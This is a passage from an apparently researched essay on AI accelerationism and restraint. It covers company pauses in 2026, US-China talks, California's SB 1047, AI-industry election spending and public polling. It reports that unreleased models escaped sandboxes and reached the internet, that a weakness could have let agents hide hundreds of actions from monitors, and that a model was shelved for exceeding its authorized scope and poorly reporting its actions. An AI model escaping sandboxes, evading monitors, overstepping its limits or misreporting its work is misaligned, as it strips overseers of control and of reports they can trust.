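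Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish researchers announced the sheep Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. The bans were easy to keep because hardly anyone wanted to break them. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the method on humans risked many miscarriages and children with birth defects, and a country that succeeded would gain little. In the table, the payoff for racing alone would be well below 3. A single violation would also do limited harm, while one defector with a superintelligence could do much more. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a court sent him to prison and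 other scientists did not follow him.

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a ban failing. A 1972 convention banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, helped to administer it, and then secretly expanded its programme, largely through a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

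The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and kept to that. Holding back alone didn't ruin it, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that held back on superintelligence might have no comparable deterrent, so the 0 in the table fits AI better than it fits biological weapons.

AI is easier to inspect than biological weapons, however. Biologists can make a weapon in a building that looks like a vaccine plant, while the largest AI systems need warehouses that use as much electricity as a city and are full of specialized chips made by a handful of companies. Satellites can find the buildings and customs officers can track the chips. Outsiders would find it much harder to know what the chips are doing, or to notice someone copying a finished model onto a few disks. A treaty that counted chips would also have to keep lowering its limits as algorithms improved.

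AI therefore has the visibility that biological weapons lacked, but also the huge rewards that cloning lacked. None of the precedents has both.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what the table would lead us to expect, because a company that promises to hold back alone while racing is a distant prospect has more to lose by keeping that promise once its rivals are close.

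In August, however, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which researchers run it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company said the pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, on models it was preparing to deploy. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

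Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that in theory any of them could have slowed down at any time. Competition, the prospect of record share sales and a White House determined to stay ahead of China stood in the way.

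Eight days later another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to find other ways out, and they found several. Agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, the company admits in a statement in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It patched the holes, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

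METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot and found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every hole affecting its production safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, the two groups said they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival deciding whether to trust OpenAI therefore had to rely on the company's own account of the fixes.

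In late September, OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorized scope or at telling users what it had done. Less than two months later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg notes that this was days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

### Restraint or repairs

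A pause counts as restraint when a company gives up something it could have had, and a company gives up nothing by holding back a product too faulty to use. By that standard, OpenAI's pauses were mostly repairs. Each followed an escape or a fault and ended when the company thought it had fixed the problem. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1, because business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

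But OpenAI says the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. If capability doubles every four months, a rival that keeps working gains about 6 per cent in eleven days. That is a small lead to give up in order to close holes that the company would have had to close anyway.

Anthropic's decision on 30 November is a better candidate. Amodei announced that the company would put off the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No accident had forced the delay. On the same assumption about doubling, six weeks let a rival gain about 27 per cent. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies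 are rarely more than a few months apart. The account also says Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last of them on 18 November. If that is right, Anthropic held back while a rival raced, which no company should do according to the table.

Several facts limit the significance of Anthropic's delay. Smaller experiments continue at the company and will recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion in a share sale eleven days earlier, so it could afford a delay better than most companies. And Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. But he says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities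 to safety work, and more than a hundred others are to follow. The company could have done less if it had only wanted to impress the public.

Anthropic's behaviour has also been a little strange. In February it withdrew its promise to pause, and in November it delayed its next model without being obliged to. Companies have shown both more and less restraint than they promised, so their promises have been a poor guide to what they do. Some of the pressure to slow down comes from their own staff. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Both companies depend on a small number of people who could easily find work elsewhere.

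Amodei thinks good behaviour can spread through competition, which he calls a race to the top. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he has found that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this tactic but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which means racing towards superintelligence and giving others a reason to race as well. The objection is strong, but a six-week delay partly answers it, since Anthropic can lose six weeks and still be near the front.

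Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company could produce a new generation every four months, a 60-day wait would stretch this to about six months, reducing three generations a year to two. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers and older models could keep working during the wait. Such a law would bind all the leading American companies, so none would fall behind the others by waiting. OpenAI asked for something similar on the same day, when it proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with common standards so that careful companies don't lose out. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

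All the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced lasted between several days and several weeks, and the companies mostly took them at different times. These pauses show that a developer can stop, but they are far shorter and less coordinated than a pause of a year or two by every developer at once. No American law could bring that about, because Chinese developers would be free to continue.

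### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' versions of the agreement, printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Americans call the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese call it AI. Both that article and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The wording commits both sides to talk but not to slow anything down.

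Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, and that this would not affect the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. They could probably agree because the competition would not be affected. Neither country's generals want a machine to start a war by itself, so neither side gave up much by promising this, and nobody outside a command post can check whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched it.

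The competition continued around the time of the meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the chip dispute as unresolved and reports that another meeting is expected in Miami in December. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, Trump told the regional summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation and anything else that might restrain AI, and that the United States would not allow it.

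Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the chip controls. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, these aims conflict. The highest safety level the leader can sustain is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If chip controls double a lead of 0.2 and leave enmity at 0.5, that maximum rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If they also double the enmity, it stays at 0.4. Whether the controls allow more time for safety therefore depends partly on how the Chinese government perceives them, and on whether the American side uses its lead to take precautions.

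Talks that begin modestly can still produce agreements. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. In August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where each could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A first agreement on AI might likewise cover only what satellites and chip sales reveal, such as the construction of very large data centres. It would leave out what companies do with the chips they already have, including running an AI that improves its successor.

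## How the two positions have influenced technologists, investors and governments

Governments and companies leave a record of the agreements they sign and the pauses they announce, but a philosopher's influence is harder to trace. An idea has influenced a decision only if the decision would have been different without it. An investor may oppose regulation because of Land's ideas, or only because they own shares in AI companies.

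### Who reads Land

The best evidence for Land's influence is that Andreessen names him, both in the manifesto and as his "favorite philosopher". But Andreessen held similar views long before he cited Land. In his 2011 essay "Why Software Is Eating the World", he argued that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy, and his firm was already investing in them. He later borrowed Land's term "techno-capital machine" but reversed Land's claim about whom the machine serves. Nobody has pointed to an investment or donation that depended on Land's influence.

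Other people in the industry read Land or go to hear him. The New Yorker reported in February 2026 that David Holz, who founded the image-generation company Midjourney, hosted the party for Land in San Francisco. Many of the young guests who followed Land out to a fire pit afterwards said they worked for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney. They asked him what the point of politics or having children was if humanity was doomed. The reporter did not find their questions especially right-wing and was struck by how unsure they seemed of the world they were building. People in the industry also told the magazine that more reading groups were taking up Land's work.

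Attending the party is good evidence of curiosity but weak evidence of agreement, since people often go to hear philosophers they think are wrong. The party had about a hundred guests, while more than 1,200 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier" later that year. Some of the guests may also have signed it.

A resemblance between what a company does and what Land wrote is the weakest evidence that he influenced it. A company that uses one AI model to build the next is doing something like the loop in Land's work, but the mathematician I. J. Good described that process in 1965, before Land began writing. An engineer can also want to automate research just to save time and money.

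On Tucker Carlson's show in October 2025, Conrad Flynn made the largest claims for Land's influence, which were about AI and demons. When Carlson asked whether this was Land's position, Flynn replied, "It's the position of a lot of these guys." Millions of people saw the programme, but neither Compact nor The New Yorker quotes anyone in the industry who claims to be conjuring demons. Land said he had "no idea" how far his influence reached. He also said he had no regular contacts in the industry, though that may have changed when he spent a week meeting people in tech a few months later.

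Some of Land's reputation for influence comes from articles about his influence. Spike Art Magazine noted that Compact and the Financial Times had written about him at nearly the same time, and that the magazine Tablet had called him "the most important name in Silicon Valley you've never heard of". Anyone who then looked him up became a new reader, so the claims about his influence helped make themselves true, which is an example of hyperstition.

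Land has little direct connection to government. Prospect observed some years ago that he lacked the access attributed to Yarvin, who reportedly had funding from Peter Thiel and the attention of Steve Bannon, then an adviser to Trump. Vice President JD Vance has since cited Yarvin as an influence. But Yarvin is known for his case against democracy, which someone could accept without taking a view on whether machines will escape human control.

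### OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit, whose directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left.

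Effective accelerationists celebrated a victory over "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and "decels" (decelerationists). They had some reason to see it that way. Toner worked on AI policy and had links to effective altruism, and Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive, had said that if AI was advancing at a speed of 10, people should slow it to 1 or 2.

Shear said that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Lawyers who reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that they had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If she is right, safety did matter to the dispute, but the directors were concerned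 with whether they could supervise Altman at all, however quickly OpenAI developed AI.

Altman fits neither label. He once posted "You cannot out-accelerate me", but in May 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Money explains a good deal of the outcome. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company. The outside directors owned no shares, because the founders had wanted people in charge who could say no without losing money. The directors did say no, but they lost to people who had a lot of money at stake. The affair supports Land's claim that commerce can overpower restraint more than it suggests that anyone at OpenAI was following him.

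### California's SB 1047

The next large fight was over SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, it covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The state could have sued a company that broke these rules, but the bill did not limit how fast anyone could improve a model.

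OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, supported it, as did Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, although a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings.

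Cost is a crude measure of danger, as Newsom said, but it is easy to check, and using it kept the rules away from small companies, which many opponents said they were worried about. Start-ups often build on models that Meta and others give away, and their investors also worried that Meta might stop if it could be liable for what strangers did with the models. People on both sides could argue about this without any view on whether history has a direction.

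After the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill of Wiener's, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2026 Wiener won a seat in Congress with help from one of the political groups now funded by the AI industry.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, an American super PAC that wants light national regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026).

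A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not be used to influence any candidate's election. Anthropic (2026) describes the purpose as public education and policy. The donation can still affect elections, because a group that receives money for education can spend more of its other money on them.

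The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge counts $50.7 million in spending by the two networks in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending on the race at $8 million and Public First's at $15 million.

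The victory also cost the network funding. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of 25 million, and the network's only named Democratic funder said he wouldn't give again. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the industry groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future spent at least 54 million dollars over the whole campaign, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First spent more than 63 million dollars, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These win rates, 85 and 59 per cent, are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because they also depend on how likely the candidates were to win without it. For example, if donations raised the chances of 48 candidates in safe seats from 95 to 96 per cent each, about 46 would win,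 but only half a seat of that total would be due to the donations. If donations instead raised the chances of 17 candidates from 40 to 59 per cent each, they would add about three seats, even though only about ten of the candidates would win.

Leading the Future did badly where it took risks. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) refers to the Senate race of Darline Graham, a Republican. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a group closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, while NDTV Profit reports $4.1 million. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But Republicans lost across the country that day, so AI alone can't explain her defeat.

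Candidates who won with the network's help may not support the policies its donors want. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

The donors may not need many loyal votes, however, because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60. Four Republicans would have to join them to pass a bill, and eleven would have to join them to override a veto by Trump.

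### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025 about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before its end. Newspapers that obtained recordings reported that he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the sort of person he had in mind. His argument runs roughly like this:

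1. People who fear a catastrophe will demand control over the technology that might cause it.
2. Such control works only if it covers the whole world.
3. A government that could enforce it everywhere would have no rivals and no outside to escape to.
4. So the demand for safety is likely to end in a tyranny that lasts.

Thiel therefore considers the pursuit of safety more dangerous than the technology. Compact describes the outcome he fears as an authoritarian world government that traps humanity in "mediocre stasis". Bayeslord had much the same fear when he helped to start e/acc. The fear is serious, and safety researchers ought to recognize it, since their own definition of existential risk includes permanent tyranny.

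The weak step is from (2) to (3). Inspectors have visited nuclear plants around the world for more than fifty years without becoming a world government. Inspectors who counted AI chips would need more power, but they wouldn't need to run schools or courts. Thiel also leaves out the danger that a company or state with the only superintelligence would have no rivals either.

Asked about the lectures, Land told Compact that Thiel was still thinking in secular historical time. Thiel campaigns against restraint because he thinks restraint could succeed, whereas Land considers it heresy to think that anyone could disrupt God's plan. Thiel's years of funding political campaigns are more consistent with his own position than with Land's.

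### Washington

American AI policy has changed direction with the presidency. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A president can't repeal a state's law by order, but the pressure may still have worked. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it.

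When Amodei and Altman asked for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also wrote in a post that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

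Trump gave his reasons in an interview quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump confirms meeting with Anthropic's Amodei, repeats dismissal of AI fears*. He said the United States was "maybe a year and a half up on China" and was building trillions of dollars' worth of facilities, "and why should we give that up?" He wants to win a race and protect an investment, and neither motive comes from Land or even from e/acc.

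His figure could also support the other side. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, a lead allows a team to be careful. If America really is eighteen months ahead, it could spend a year on safety and still be six months ahead, provided that China didn't speed up in the meantime or copy American work. A country with no lead would find it much harder to grant Amodei's request.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to 'self-police'* reports that each company is to set up internal controls and a team to run them, work with outside auditors, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. The accord contains no penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes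 him promising the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology. By early December the companies had agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to convene the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

The accord provides for outside auditors, part of what Amodei had asked for, but it does not limit how fast a company can train its next model.

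Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The change could complicate Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence. If officials use the same word for a chatbot that helps with passport applications, anyone drafting such a ban will have to define carefully what it covers.

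Trump's new AI task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). Congress is divided as well. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes proposals for safety standards, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", with no agreement on which of them could pass.

One of these drafts reflects safety researchers' ideas most clearly. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, and that her version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. For decades, mainly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a few worried philosophers discussed that feedback loop. Trahan's Republican co-author has not yet agreed to her changes.

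### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen offered an explanation for why companies ask for regulation, using a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they closed the legal competition for a day. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to keep out new competitors.

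The danger he describes is real, because a licence that costs 10 million dollars a year would ruin a start-up but barely affect a company with revenues in the tens of billions. But the comparison fits his own side just as well, since Verdon's followers believe that growth is good for civilization, and investors who make money from growth welcome their support.

The table sets out what each actor's business would lead us to expect if nobody involved had ever read any philosophy.

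| Actor | What its business predicts | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in start-ups | Opposition to rules that make models scarcer or dearer | Opposed SB 1047 and helped to fund Leading the Future |
| Nvidia, a seller of AI chips | Opposition to a slowdown and to export limits | Its chief executive played down fears of runaway AI and lobbied to sell chips to China |
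| OpenAI, a leading developer | Opposition to state laws, but tolerance for national rules that also bind its rivals | Opposed SB 1047, and in 2026 asked for shared national limits |
| Anthropic, a developer that sells largely to businesses | Support for rules it already meets, and for chip limits on Chinese rivals | Gave SB 1047 qualified support, paid for pro-regulation advocacy and delayed its own next model |
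| xAI, a late starter | A wish to see the leaders slowed | Musk, its founder, signed the 2023 pause letter and supported SB 1047 |

Self-interest explains the positions here well, perhaps too well. Anthropic would have had to pay to comply with SB 1047, so opposing the bill would also have looked self-interested. Neither support nor opposition would have counted against this explanation, a defect it shares with Land's theory of the Cathedral.

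Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of belief. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. Anthropic also made a sacrifice when it delayed for six weeks, as did the OpenAI employees who protested, if they angered their company's president.

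It is harder to find accelerationists who have acted on their beliefs at their own expense, because someone who believes in AI and invests in it can act on the belief and profit at the same time. Andreessen may be sincere, but his donations don't reveal whether belief or financial interest motivated him, and he would probably have made many of them even if Land had never written anything.

### What researchers and the public want

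AI researchers hold a range of views on how fast AI should progress. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. They asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The survey took place nearly three years before the attack on Hugging Face, and some of the researchers may have changed their minds since.

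Experts and the public agree more about regulation than about speed. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts answered "not far enough".

Americans have given cautious answers to questions about pace for years:

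- In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 voters whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up, and 72 per cent chose slowing down, against 8 per cent for speeding up. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned the poll.
- In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another campaigner, polled 2,000 adults. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 per cent preferred fast, unregulated development.
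- In September 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's December article.

The questions differ too much to show a trend. Answering "too fast" also doesn't necessarily mean that someone wants a pause, because none of these pollsters asked how much longer people would wait for a new medicine in return for one.

Exit polls from November 2026 suggest that AI now affects how people vote. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But the second question combined AI with data centres, so it did not separate voters angry about their electricity bills from those who feared extinction. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres,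 though developers can often build in another city instead. The public now sides with people like Amodei, but not necessarily for the same reasons, and a bill that lowered electricity prices might satisfy many of these voters without reducing the risk of runaway AI.

### Critics of the two-camp picture

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres think that accelerationists and safety researchers share a set of related beliefs. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) they coined an acronym for these beliefs: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these hold that people should use technology to surpass human limits, spread into space or secure a vast future, and Gebru and Torres trace them back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that both sides want a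 machine that brings about utopia and disagree only about how likely it is to kill everyone. They also argue that both sides overlook people whom AI already harms, such as the low-paid workers who label its training data.

The two camps have overlapping histories. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Yudkowsky wrote for the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager and at first wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as possible. Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in its early years, long before he portrayed Yudkowsky as a herald of the Antichrist. Effective altruists helped fund OpenAI and Anthropic.

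A shared origin doesn't show that either side is wrong, however, just as chemistry isn't wrong because it grew out of alchemy. Nor does it make the present disagreement small, because a permanent halt and a race are very different policies. The eugenics charge also fits some members of the family much better than others, and it doesn't apply to Jonas, who wanted to protect human nature as it is. Gebru and Torres are more persuasive on engineering. They argue that a system that is supposed to do anything has no specification to test it against, so developers should build tools for definite tasks instead. A safety researcher could agree with that without accepting their history.

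Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh object to the two camps for a different reason. Their review of AI safety research, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found that much of it concerns practical problems, such as systems that fail on unfamiliar data or that attackers can fool. They worry that if "safety" comes to mean preventing extinction, people who doubt that AI will cause extinction will resist all safety measures. Trump's response to Amodei suggests that the worry is justified. He dismissed the fear of catastrophe and the call for guardrails together, although a bank needs protection against rogue agents even if they never threaten humanity.

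Forlini reports that people in China see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and that a foreign ministry spokesman called the discussion "fear-mongering". The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate. On this view, restraint and acceleration are compatible, because a country that is ahead can keep its lead while recommending restraint to others.

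Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, questions both camps' assumption that technology is one universal process that some countries have taken further than others. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he argues that each culture has fitted its techniques into its own picture of the moral and natural order, and he criticizes Promethean accelerationists for treating Europe's version as everyone's. He points out that Chinese myth has no Prometheus who steals fire from the gods. Instead, ancient sages taught people to use fire and grow crops. Because a chip works the same way in Shanghai as in San Francisco, Hui's argument applies more to what people build machines for than to what the machines can do.

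Chinese policy doesn't fit either camp. Since August 2023 companies have had to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment before offering them, which is closer to the strong precautionary principle than anything in American law. But the officials who assess them are largely concerned with political content. In August 2025 the government also published a plan to use AI agents and devices across most of the economy by 2027.
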